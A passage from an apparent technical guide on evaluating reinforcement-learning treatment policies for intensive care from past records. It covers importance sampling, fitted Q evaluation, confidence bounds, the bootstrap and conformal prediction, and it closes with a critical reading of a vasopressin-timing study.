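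*Model-based evaluation* estimates how likely each next state is after each action, then simulates patients treated under the policy and averages their outcomes. Its errors compound over the simulation. If a simulated patient has a 2% chance of leaving a realistic course at each step, about 30% will have left it after 18 steps. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of this kind for patients coming off a heart pump. The records were sparse for unstable patients with the pump at a low setting, when a weaning mistake would do the most damage. If developers also train the policy on the simulator, the policy can exploit the simulator's mistakes, and a test on the same simulator won't expose them.

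Converting a policy's estimated value into a death rate is a quick way to catch an implausibly high estimate. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21% of patients died, so the doctors' policy has a value of about 30 after discounting. A value of 50 would mean no deaths, and 70 would also require much shorter stays. The AI Clinician's estimates used a different discount, but even with no discounting they imply that mortality would fall from about 22% to about 8%. Preventing nearly two-thirds of deaths by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be an extraordinary advance.

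### Correcting the prediction with real outcomes

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a prediction such as FQE's and uses importance weights to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_{i,1})+\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}w_{i,1:t}\big(r_{i,t}+\gamma\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted value of following the policy from state $s$, and $w_{i,1:t}$ is the product of the factors up to step $t$. The inner bracket is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

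Suppose that, for a single decision, the model predicts that 80% of patients will survive on dose A. Doctors gave A to 20 of 100 patients, and 14 of the 20 survived instead of the predicted 16. Each of the 20 has a weight of 5, so the correction is 5 × (14 − 16) / 100, or −0.10, and the estimate drops to 70%. The method is guaranteed to give the right answer in large samples only if at least one of the two components, the predictions or the weights, is right. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the method still depends on the effective sample size, because the correction comes from the same few patients.

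Gottesman and colleagues compared these methods on 19,275 sepsis patients. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. The unweighted estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible one, −100 to 100. The weighted doubly robust estimates varied less and seemed to favor the learned policy over the doctors' treatment. But they also gave the learned policy a value close to those of random doses and no treatment. With a weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model, the learned policy's apparent lead disappeared. Much of that lead may have come from the doubly robust estimator's model overestimating the policy's value.

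### How withholding treatment can score well

Estimates from past records may not distinguish a policy of no treatment from a good one, as Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, who account for most of the deaths. If a policy withholds treatment from these patients, their records don't match the policy, so their weights go towards zero and most of the deaths drop out of the score.

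In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with one treatment decision each, 800 are moderately ill and 200 are critically ill. None of the moderately ill patients gets a vasopressor, and 760 survive. All of the critically ill patients get the drug, and 120 survive, so overall survival is 88%. To evaluate a policy that never gives the drug, weighted importance sampling assigns a weight of 1 to each moderately ill patient and 0 to each critically ill patient. It therefore estimates survival at 760 out of 800, or 95%. If only 20 of the critically ill patients would survive without the drug, the policy's true survival rate is 78%. This means 100 more patients would die under the policy than under the doctors' decisions, even though its estimated survival rate is seven percentage points higher.

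The effective sample size does not show whether the records cover everything the policy would do, because 800 equal weights give a reassuring 800. The average weight is more useful, since it should be about 1 when coverage is complete. Here it is 0.8 because a fifth of the patients have dropped out. In long episodes, though, the average weight varies too much to be reliable.

If doctors had left one of the 200 untreated, that patient would have a weight of 200. The estimate would be 76% if she died and 96% if she lived. The effective sample size would fall from 800 to about 25, even though the data had become slightly more informative. Her outcome might also be a poor guide to how other patients would fare without the drug. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that when doctors withhold treatment from a critically ill patient, it is usually because the family has decided to stop.

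Learning can produce such policies. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, aggressive treatment of these patients often ended in death, and there was almost no data on minimal treatment, so minimal treatment looked better. Nanayakkara and colleagues responded by moving their off-policy estimates to a supplement and judging their policy mainly by whether it made physiological sense. This check guards against absurd advice, but it can't show whether plausible advice is better than what doctors already do.

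### Keeping to actions the records support

A more direct method is to stop the policy from recommending actions that doctors rarely took. Requiring a minimum number of examples for each action in each state would prevent the policy above from withholding the drug from critically ill patients, because no doctor did that. The rule works only if the states distinguish critically ill patients from the others. If all 1,000 patients shared a state, 800 examples would appear to support withholding the drug, even from the critically ill.

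The rule can take several forms. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) considers only settings that are sufficiently likely under a model of the doctors' behaviour. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) lets its ventilator policy change each of two settings by at most one level at a time. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds policies from the treatments clinicians most often choose.

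Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues grouped hourly readings from the 78 children on heart-lung support into 100 clusters and counted how often clinicians had taken each action in each cluster. At each hour, their policy could raise, lower or leave alone each of four controls, such as blood flow through the machine. An action counted as supported if it had at least 5, 10 or 15 examples, depending on the threshold. The policy kept the clinicians' probability for each unsupported action and gave the remaining probability to the supported action with the highest Q-value. For example, if clinicians left the flow alone in 50 of a cluster's hours, raised it in 8 and lowered it in 2, a policy with a threshold of 5 would lower it with probability 2/60. The other 58/60 would go to leaving it alone or raising it, whichever had the higher Q-value.

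| Policy | FQE value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No support rule | −0.18 | 68% |
| At least 5 examples | −3.04 | 20% |
| At least 10 examples | −3.56 | 11% |
| At least 15 examples | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

The unrestricted policy has by far the best score, but it departs from the clinicians most often, so its score relies most on predictions about actions they rarely took. Limiting it to supported actions lowers the estimate by nearly three points. FQE alone can't show whether those points were a real benefit or an error in the estimate. Importance sampling would not have resolved this, because with stays averaging 80 hours, a policy that matched the clinicians 90% of the time would match a whole stay for only about one in 4,600 patients.

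The counts can also mislead because they are of hours, not patients, and five consecutive hours can come from one child. The study had an average of about 60 hours in each of its 100 clusters, and fewer in each training set. An auditor should ask for a table with one row per state, showing the recommended action and how many different patients received it. Good support at every step doesn't guarantee support for a whole course of treatment. In the ten-step example, half the patients in every state got the recommended action, but only about ten of the 10,000 got it at every step.

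### A case with enough matching patients

The estimate is more reliable when the policy makes fewer choices and often leaves them to the doctor. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies a daily yes-or-no decision about loop diuretics, which help the body shed excess fluid. It uses 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen, training on those from 2015 to 2018 and testing on the 6,805 from 2019.

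Developers usually divide the training records at random, learn candidate policies from one part and pick the one that performs best on the other. A different division can produce a different winner, which a single final score does not show. To address this, Lee and colleagues made ten divisions and averaged each candidate's performance over them. They chose the definition of the patient states as part of the same process, and they rejected any candidate whose effective sample size was below 10% of the number of validation patients. Then they retrained the winning design on all the records up to 2018.

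A state-by-state account of the final policy lets a doctor see exactly what would change. The policy had 60 states. In 36 of them the choice seemed to make little difference, so the policy left it to the clinicians. In 22 it recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two it always recommended the drug, which clinicians had given only about a third of the time, in 454 of 1,326 daily decisions in one state and 568 of 1,614 in the other.

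Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with an effective sample size of 3,168, though the range around that reduction just reached zero. Among the 2,152 patients who passed through either of the two unusual states, the estimate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. These reductions correspond to about 35 fewer deaths overall and about 34 fewer in that group, so nearly all the benefit seems to come from the two states. The comparison within that group is also less reliable, because earlier treatment can affect which patients reach those states.

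To see what each part of the pipeline contributed, Lee and colleagues removed parts and recorded the worst result:

| Divisions of the data | State definitions tried | Worst estimated mortality | Resamples in which the policy beat clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 7.5% | 20% |
| One | Several | 6.2% | 45% |
| Ten | One | 6.0% | 71% |
| Ten | Several | 5.7% | 97% |

The bottom row is identical to the study's main result, so the comparison appears to be between one policy and the worst of several, which makes the full pipeline look better than it should. Even so, the top row shows that one unlucky division of the data could have left a developer with a policy whose estimated mortality was higher than the 6.2% under clinicians. Without the rule that left unimportant choices to clinicians, no candidate reached the 10% threshold.

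A large effective sample size indicates that a policy stays close to what clinicians already do, and a policy that copied them exactly would have one of 100%. Lee and colleagues got a usable estimate largely because their policy changes so little of the clinicians' practice, which also means it can offer only a small benefit.

### Choosing an estimator, and when to stop

Weighted importance sampling is a good main estimate when episodes are short, actions are few and the policy is close to usual practice, because it averages the outcomes of real patients. When a few patients carry most of the weight, FQE is the better choice, though Rhee calls it only the "least problematic" option for the stroke data. Rhee uses the same 10% threshold as Lee and colleagues to decide when weights are usable. A percentage is a crude test, because 10% of 300 patients is 30, which at 6% mortality means about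 two deaths. A doubly robust estimate is a useful check on FQE when a few hundred effective patients remain. Simulation is better for finding strange behaviour than for producing the main estimate. Developers should name their main estimator in advance, because otherwise they can report whichever gives the highest value.

Evaluators should also test the estimator on the clinicians' own policy, whose outcomes are already in the records. Importance sampling passes this test automatically because every weight is 1, but fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and simulation can fail it. If their estimates don't match the observed mortality, there is little reason to trust them on an untried policy.

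Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence than it seems because they share assumptions. For example, they all use the same states and reward. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats agreement as a diagnostic that doesn't replace examining those assumptions. In Rhee's study, FQE put the learned policy 0.0069 ahead of the doctors, on a scale where one point of a seven-level disability score is worth 0.167. Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted at admission from each patient's reward and repeated the analysis. The lead fell to 0.0033, too small to distinguish from zero. The policy can't affect a patient's prognosis at admission, so with an exact method the subtraction would not have changed the lead. An auditor can ask for this test whenever the reward is a final outcome.

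Changing the reward is another useful test. Roggeveen and colleagues evaluated 138,240 ventilator policies on roughly 335 test admissions, and 17,182 scored well. When the researchers changed the balance between short-term and final rewards, 44% of those no longer did. With so many policies and so few patients, some were bound to score well by luck. One policy that scored well under both rewards came from a model biased against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen, and the researchers thought this bias could rule it out for clinical use.

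If FQE shows a benefit but a weighted estimate with an effective sample size of hundreds of patients shows harm, the hospital can't tell whether the policy would increase or reduce deaths. It should not adopt the policy until the developers find the cause of the disagreement. Nor should it adopt a policy that the chosen estimator can't distinguish from random doses or no treatment. If two estimators agree that there is a benefit and differ only on its size, the hospital can plan on the smaller figure. A weighted estimate with an effective sample size of two neither supports nor contradicts FQE, and FQE alone is too little evidence for a decision about life-saving treatment.

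The auditor should also ask the developers to recalculate the policy's value with clinicians making the decisions in every poorly supported state. If the benefit disappears, it came from advice that almost no patient in the records had received.

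## Putting an interval around the value

Suppose an estimator puts survival at 83% under a learned policy and 80% under current practice. The policy may be better, or the patients whose treatment happened to match it may have been lucky. An interval around the three-point difference shows how much of it luck could explain. If the interval runs from 1 to 5 points, luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If it runs from −9 to 15, the policy could save many lives or cause many deaths, and the hospital has too few usable records to tell which.

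A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage that actually contain it is the procedure's *coverage*. A nominal 95% interval with 80% coverage misses the true value four times as often as it should. Some methods calculate only the lower end of the interval, which matters most for adoption because it shows how badly the policy might do.

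### What a guarantee costs

*Concentration bounds* limit how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever distribution the observations follow. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, needs only the number of observations $n$ and their range $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average exceeds the expected value by no more than

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

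In the ten-step example, survival scores 1 and death scores 0. The 10,000 stays have weights of up to 1,024, so each weighted outcome lies between 0 and 1,024. For a 95% lower bound, the margin is $1{,}024\times\sqrt{3.00/20{,}000}$, or about 12.5. Survival rates lie between 0 and 1, so a margin this wide makes the bound uninformative. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 157 million stays.

A doubly robust estimate has the same problem, because its range also depends on the largest weights. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the two-sided version of the formula, which makes the margin 13.9 here. It adds that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so researchers use normal approximations instead.

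Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which many outcomes sit at either extreme. In the example, nearly all the weighted outcomes are zero. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) took advantage of such patterns in a bound that *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) restates and reuses. They first cap each weighted outcome at a chosen level $c$, so that $Y_i=\min(w_iG_i,\,c)$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped outcomes is also a lower bound for the policy's value. If every stay has the same cap, the bound is

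$$V\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average of the capped outcomes and $s_Y^2$ is their sample variance. The first penalty is small when the outcomes vary little, and the second is small when the cap is low.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 stays match the policy and eight of those patients survive. With a cap of 1,024, the average is 0.82, and subtracting the two penalties of 0.79 and 0.88 gives a lower bound of −0.85. A lower cap shrinks all three terms in proportion, so it brings the bound closer to zero but never above it. The bound therefore adds no information, because a survival rate cannot be negative.

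*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports a similar result from a simulated test. Its researchers tried five caps for the older bound and kept the best, which gave 95% lower bounds between −0.009 and −0.0003. Their own method reached 0.85, on a scale where the true value appears to be 1. But the test put the older bound at a disadvantage. The paper notes that a tight bound can take 10 million episodes, and the comparison seems to have used no more than 30, since the reported figures are exactly what the last penalty gives for a cap of 0.001 and samples of 2, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 30 episodes.

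More familiar margins suit importance weights badly, as *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) explains. A margin based on Student's t-distribution requires an estimate of the variance, which comes from the same few heavily weighted episodes. Bernstein's inequalities also use the variance, but they are hard to apply when extreme weights are common. The paper turns to Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a finite variance. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it gives a margin of at most

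$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{E}[w^2]}{n}}$$

In the example, $\mathrm{E}[w^2]$ is 1,024, so the margin is 1.39. The table compares these margins for a one-sided 95% bound when true survival under the policy is 80%:

| Method | Margin with 10,000 stays | Stays needed for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 12.5 | 157 million |
| Thomas and colleagues, cap of 1,024 | 1.67 | 770,000 |
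| Cantelli | 1.39 | 1.9 million |
| Normal approximation, weighted importance sampling | 0.21 | 44,000 |

Only the normal approximation gives a useful interval for 10,000 stays, but it has no guarantee at that size because it assumes that an average over about ten patients follows a bell curve. The guarantees behind the other three can also fail if the estimated behaviour policy is wrong, however many patients there are.

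Other methods get narrower bounds by assuming more. *Lipschitz Value Iteration* assumes a limit on how much Q-values can differ between similar states and actions. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) assumes that the true Q-function belongs to a family the developer has chosen, and that episodes never end. An auditor can't fully confirm such assumptions from the records, but has to accept them to accept the narrower interval.

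### Resampling the patients

The *bootstrap* draws new samples from the patients already in the records to estimate how much the result would vary. A program draws 10,000 stays at random from the original 10,000, returning each stay before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the policy's value and repeats the process, perhaps 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The program should draw whole stays, because decisions about the same patient are related. It should also re-estimate the behaviour policy each time, or the interval will leave out errors in the weights.

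With eight survivors among ten matching patients, weighted importance sampling estimates survival at 80%, with a bootstrap interval from about 50% to 100%. This is much more informative than a margin of 12.5, but bootstrap intervals can be too narrow. If all ten patients had survived, almost every resample would put survival at 100%, and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. If true survival were 80%, ten matching patients would all survive 11% of the time, so this failure alone would make a 95% interval miss the true value more than 5% of the time. An exact one-sided calculation for ten survivors out of ten rules out only survival rates below 74%.

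Unequal weights can cause a similar problem. Suppose one survivor carries two-thirds of the total weight and half of the remaining weight belongs to other survivors. The estimated survival rate is 83%, but it would have been 17% if that patient had died. The bootstrap can leave her out or count her more than once, but it can't change her outcome, so hardly any resamples will come near 17%.

The bootstrap also cannot add kinds of patients who are missing from the records. The policy that never gives vasopressors has an estimated survival of 95% and a true survival of 78%. Its bootstrap interval would run from about 93.5% to 96.5% and miss the true value, because no resample could include an untreated critically ill patient.

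The bootstrap also works with fitted Q-evaluation, but the Q-function must be fitted again for every resample, which can take a lot of computing when it is a neural network. Ramprasad, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Online Bootstrap Inference For Policy Evaluation In Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method by Hao and colleagues (2021) that uses smaller subsamples. An estimate from a quarter of the patients varies about twice as much as one from all of them, so such a method has to adjust for this. Ramprasad and colleagues developed a version of the bootstrap that updates its estimates as data arrive, without storing past observations. They proved that its intervals reach the right coverage as the data grow, and in their experiments it performed about as well as the ordinary bootstrap.

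A bootstrap interval around fitted Q-evaluation can be narrow because the model makes the same mistake in every resample. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026), a master's thesis, compares three vasopressor policies using records of 54,551 intensive care stays, which averaged about 100 hourly decisions each. A few large weights made some of the weighted importance sampling estimates unstable. Fitted Q-evaluation gave narrower intervals, but the policies' intervals overlapped with one another under both methods.

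The two estimators also disagreed widely. For a policy trained to avoid poorly supported actions, weighted importance sampling gave a value of −0.008 and fitted Q-evaluation gave −97.7. A narrow interval around the second figure doesn't reveal this disagreement. Chun reports no value for the clinicians, so the intervals can't show whether any of the policies improved on current care. The average reward in the held-out stays would have made that comparison possible.

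### Intervals from a fitted value function

Large-sample methods calculate the uncertainty from a formula instead of resampling. Ramprasad and colleagues cite one by Shi and colleagues (2021), which approximates the Q-function by a weighted sum of simpler functions of the state and action. With enough data, and a sum flexible enough to come close to the true Q-function, the errors in the fitted coefficients roughly follow a normal distribution. For a fixed set of starting patients, the interval is

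$$\hat V\pm1.96\sqrt{m^\top\hat\Sigma\,m}$$

Here $m$ contains the average of each simple function over the patients' first states, paired with the actions the policy would take there, and $\hat\Sigma$ describes how much the fitted coefficients would vary together from sample to sample.

The simplest case has one decision and a separate average for each combination of state and dose. Suppose half of all patients start in a state with 900 records of the recommended dose, and the other half in a state with only six. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.4 in both. The standard error is

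$$\sqrt{0.5^2\times\frac{0.4^2}{900}+0.5^2\times\frac{0.4^2}{6}}\approx0.082$$

That makes the margin 0.16. More than 99% of the variance comes from the state with six records, so an auditor can see the main source of uncertainty. But the formula also assumes that the average of those six outcomes is roughly normally distributed. And if the chosen functions can't represent the true Q-values, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

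A Bayesian method instead draws many plausible models from a posterior distribution, calculates the policy's value in each, and reports the range that contains most of the results.

### The next patient

Each of these intervals is for an average over patients, whereas a *prediction interval* covers one future outcome. Even if a hospital had enough data to learn that survival under a policy is between 79% and 81%, a 95% prediction interval for the next patient would have to include both survival and death. Prediction intervals are more useful when the outcome has many possible values, such as the percentage of time a patient's glucose stays in the target range.

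*Conformal prediction* builds such an interval from past errors. Suppose a model predicts time in range, and the developers set aside 99 patients it didn't learn from. They sort the model's absolute errors for these patients from smallest to largest. If the 90th smallest is 14 percentage points and the model predicts 70% for a new patient, her interval runs from 56% to 84%. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th.

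A poor model can still be used, but its intervals will be wide. If the outcomes vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, the 90% margin for the average error of those 99 patients is 1.4 points. More patients would shrink that margin, but the margin for a single patient would stay at about 14 points.

The guarantee depends on the new patient being like the 99 patients, a condition called *exchangeability*. A policy that changes treatment violates this condition, because the 99 received the treatment their doctors chose. To correct for this, the program can apply importance weights to the patients' errors before it finds the 90% point.

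Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, use a different correction for one-step decision problems, called contextual bandits. They keep each past patient with probability $w/B$, where $w$ is the patient's weight and $B$ is the largest possible weight. The remaining patients resemble a sample treated under the new policy, so the method doesn't require a model of the full distribution of outcomes.

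The selection discards a lot of data, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, keeping on average only one patient in $B$. Suppose a policy recommends one dose per state, and in one state doctors gave that dose to only 5% of patients. $B$ is then at least 20, so no more than about 500 of 10,000 patients would remain, even if doctors usually agreed with the policy in every other state.

Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covers 90% of future patients on average over all the sets of past patients that a hospital might have collected. The hospital has only one set, and intervals based on it might cover just 85%. Wan and colleagues' main contribution is to let the user choose how confident to be that intervals from this particular set will reach the target. With 100 past patients after selection, the ordinary method uses the 91st smallest error for 90% coverage, while theirs uses the 95th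 to be 90% confident of reaching that coverage.

Wan and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs of 2,000 records each, with a target coverage of 80%. An earlier conformal method generally fell short because it relied on a model of the rewards that had the wrong shape. The two methods based on selecting patients reached the target in most cases. Their intervals widened only moderately as the required confidence rose from 50% to 99%. The simulated change of policy was mild, though, since the new policy chose actions around the same average as the old one, with less spread.

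Intervals can have the correct coverage overall but much lower coverage for some patients than for others. If they cover 95% of outcomes for the four patients in five who are moderately ill and only 70% for the sickest fifth, overall coverage is 90%. Wan and colleagues note that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions. Developers can still measure coverage separately in the groups that matter most.

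### Many decisions ahead

Over a long episode, the weights multiply, leaving few patients with enough weight to affect the result. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by using short fragments of episodes. They first fit a model that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards from each state. For each fragment of $k$ steps from the held-out records, they add up the observed rewards, then add a value drawn from the model's predicted distribution of the rewards that follow. The error is the difference between this total and the value the model predicted at the start of the fragment.

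The program then samples fragments according to their weights, which now account for only $k$ decisions and any difference in starting states. In the ten-step example, about one fragment in eight would match the policy for three steps, while one stay in 1,024 would match it for all ten. The program uses the 90th percentile of the sampled errors to form an interval, repeats the process many times, and combines the intervals.

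Gan and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with two states, 400 episodes of 30 steps and a target of 90%:

| Steps observed ($k$) | Coverage, same policy | Length, same policy | Coverage, new policy | Length, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.56 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.50 | 94% | 9.26 |

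Interval lengths are in units of total discounted reward, where the average reward per step is 1 or 2. Gan and colleagues recommend two or three steps. Intervals taken from the model's predicted distribution without the conformal correction covered too few outcomes.

These results are good, but the case was easy. No step in the two-state problem had a weight above 1.5, so a three-step weight could not exceed about 3.4, whereas each match in the ten-step example doubles the weight. The results also depend on a setting that controls how the program combines its intervals. Changing it altered their average length by about a quarter for two-step fragments under the new policy. Gan and colleagues chose the setting by simulating episodes long enough to reveal the true totals, which a hospital can't do with its charts.

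Their theory shows how the method might fare in intensive care. With a very large number of fragments, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}|\hat w-w|-\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathrm{E}[W]}$$

The target is $1-\alpha$, and the next term is the average error in the weights. $W$ measures how far the model's predicted distributions are from the true ones, and $L$ limits how tightly the true outcomes can cluster. Observing more steps shrinks $\gamma^k$, which reduces the effect of the model's errors. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.8, three steps cut $\gamma^k$ to about half, but with 0.99 that takes 69 steps, and the weights would again multiply across all of them.

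When a sepsis policy is rewarded only for survival, most three-step fragments end before any reward arrives, so the program would mainly compare the model's predictions with one another. The theory also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some minimum probability in every state, and that outcomes vary continuously, but survival is binary.

### Planning the comparison and testing the interval

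Before anyone looks at outcomes in the test records, the developers and the hospital should name the policy, the outcome, the estimator and the type of interval. They should also agree on what counts as current practice and on the smallest gain that would justify adoption.

A hospital can often tell whether its records are sufficient before outcomes are available. Importance weights depend on the treatments patients received, not on how they fared, so the effective sample size can be calculated without outcomes. With survival near 80%, a two-sided 95% margin of three points requires an effective sample of about 680 patients. In the ten-step example, that would take about 700,000 stays. A hospital that has 10,000 stays and wants to detect a three-point gain can stop the evaluation or ask for a policy closer to current practice.

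The test patients' data should not have been used to train the policy, choose among candidates or set a cap on the weights. Suppose developers compare 20 policies that are all exactly as good as the clinicians. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one policy will have a 95% interval for its gain entirely above zero. If the developers chose that policy and reported the same interval, instead of computing a new one on fresh patients, a chance result would look like evidence of a gain.

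The main result should be an interval for the difference from current practice. Separate intervals can mislead, even when both are correct. Suppose estimated survival is 83% under the policy and 80% under the clinicians, each with a margin of three points, so the intervals overlap. If the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −1.2 to 7.2 points. But the same patients contribute to both estimates, so the errors can be correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the interval would run from about 1.7 to 4.3 points, which excludes zero. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation if the program subtracts one value from the other within each resample.

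Finally, the developers should test the interval's coverage in a simulator. They program a simulated clinician, use it to generate 1,000 sets of records, each the size of the hospital's test set, and run the whole evaluation on each set. They also run the learned policy on a very large number of simulated patients to find its true value. The coverage is the share of the 1,000 intervals that contain this value. With 1,000 repetitions, a measured coverage of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

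The developers should report the intervals' average length alongside their coverage, since an interval from 0% to 100% survival always contains the true value. They should also count the intervals that lie entirely above the true value, because those could lead a hospital to adopt a harmful policy. If nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, the developers can widen them or change methods, then repeat the test in a simulator they haven't used for tuning. The simulated clinician has to depart from the learned policy as often as real doctors do, with a similar effective sample size. Otherwise the test will include more patients whose treatment matches the policy than the hospital's data does, and the coverage will look better than it is.

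## What the interval leaves out, shown on a vasopressin study

In simulator tests of coverage, the simulated clinician decides from variables that the program records, but real doctors also act on information that never reaches the chart. Intervals with the right coverage in the simulator can therefore miss the true value too often in a hospital.

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, should also get vasopressin. Their JAMA study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covers 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, and both of its main intervals favour the learned rule.

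### A rule that treats nearly everyone

The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. They divided each record into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours after shock began. At each step, the rule uses the patient's baseline characteristics and 14 hourly variables to determine whether to start vasopressin. It doesn't cover the dose or when to stop.

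In the external hospitals, the rule and the clinicians differed mainly in how many patients they would treat:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at the start (0–24) | 9 | 7 |

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a review site for intensive care doctors, describes the reward behind this rule. Each hour of survival adds 1 point, and death subtracts 20. A drop in the organ-failure score adds 3, while falling lactate, a blood pressure brought back up to 65, and a lower norepinephrine dose add 1 each. Counting only the points for survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44.

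*ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, warns that the small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, so it can earn these rewards without preventing a death. This may partly explain why the rule gives it to 87% of patients.

### What the 31 points measure

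Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value at 31 points above the clinicians', with a bootstrap 95% interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 held-out California patients alone, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. Because that interval contains both 31 and zero, the California result neither confirms nor contradicts the main one.

It is hard to say what 31 points would mean for patients. A death subtracts 20 points, so even a change from certain death to certain survival would add only 20, before counting the extra hours alive and the physiological improvements. The article also gives a difference for each part of the reward, from 25 for lactate to 35 for norepinephrine, with 29 for mortality. These don't add up to 31, and no weighted average of them should have an interval as wide as 15 to 52, because the widest interval among them runs from 26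 to 49. A hospital would need the developers to explain the scale.

The main article gives no effective sample size, so an adopter should look for one in the supplement or ask the developers, but the article's patient counts allow a rough estimate. Clinicians gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but only 338 of them, or 14%, got it in the hour the rule chose. If all 2,362 belong to the external data, subtraction shows that neither the rule nor the clinicians ever started the drug for another 509 external patients. Adding the 338 gives about 847 patients out of 10,217 whose treatment matched the rule throughout, and unequal weights would shrink the effective number further. More patients would count if the developers weighted each hour's reward separately or allowed the rule some randomness.

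The main article gives no measure of certainty for individual patients either, although The Bottom Line points out that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

### Agreeing for an hour and following the rule

The study's other main result is about deaths in hospital. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying (the probability of death divided by the probability of survival) were 0.81 times as high when care agreed with the rule as when it didn't, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.91.

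Murray and colleagues read this as the projected effect of letting the model guide treatment. About 41% of the external patients died, so on that reading mortality would fall to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients. But the regression compared hours in which the doctor's action matched the rule's recommendation with hours in which it didn't, rather than comparing policies.

Suppose the rule would start vasopressin in hour 5 for two patients. One gets it then and survives. The other never gets it and dies in hour 12. Both patients' care agrees with the rule for the first four hours, because neither the rule nor their doctors start the drug then. These hours count as agreement even for the second patient, whose doctors never followed the one recommendation that would have changed her treatment. Since only 338 patients got vasopressin in the hour the rule chose, much of the agreement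 in OVISS was probably agreement not to start the drug.

The odds ratio also measures an association with agreement in single hours, taking the rest of each patient's treatment as the doctors gave it. It does not measure the policy's value, which depends on following the rule throughout, including after an early dose has changed the patient's condition. The regression used weights, and The Bottom Line notes that the researchers capped the extreme ones. It asks how many they capped, because capping adds bias.

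### A cause missing from the charts

Suppose vasopressin had no effect on survival. A team that watches its patients closely will notice falling blood pressure early and start the drug early, as the rule recommends. The same team will also drain an abscess sooner, which does save lives. In the records, patients treated as the rule recommends would die less often because of this other care.

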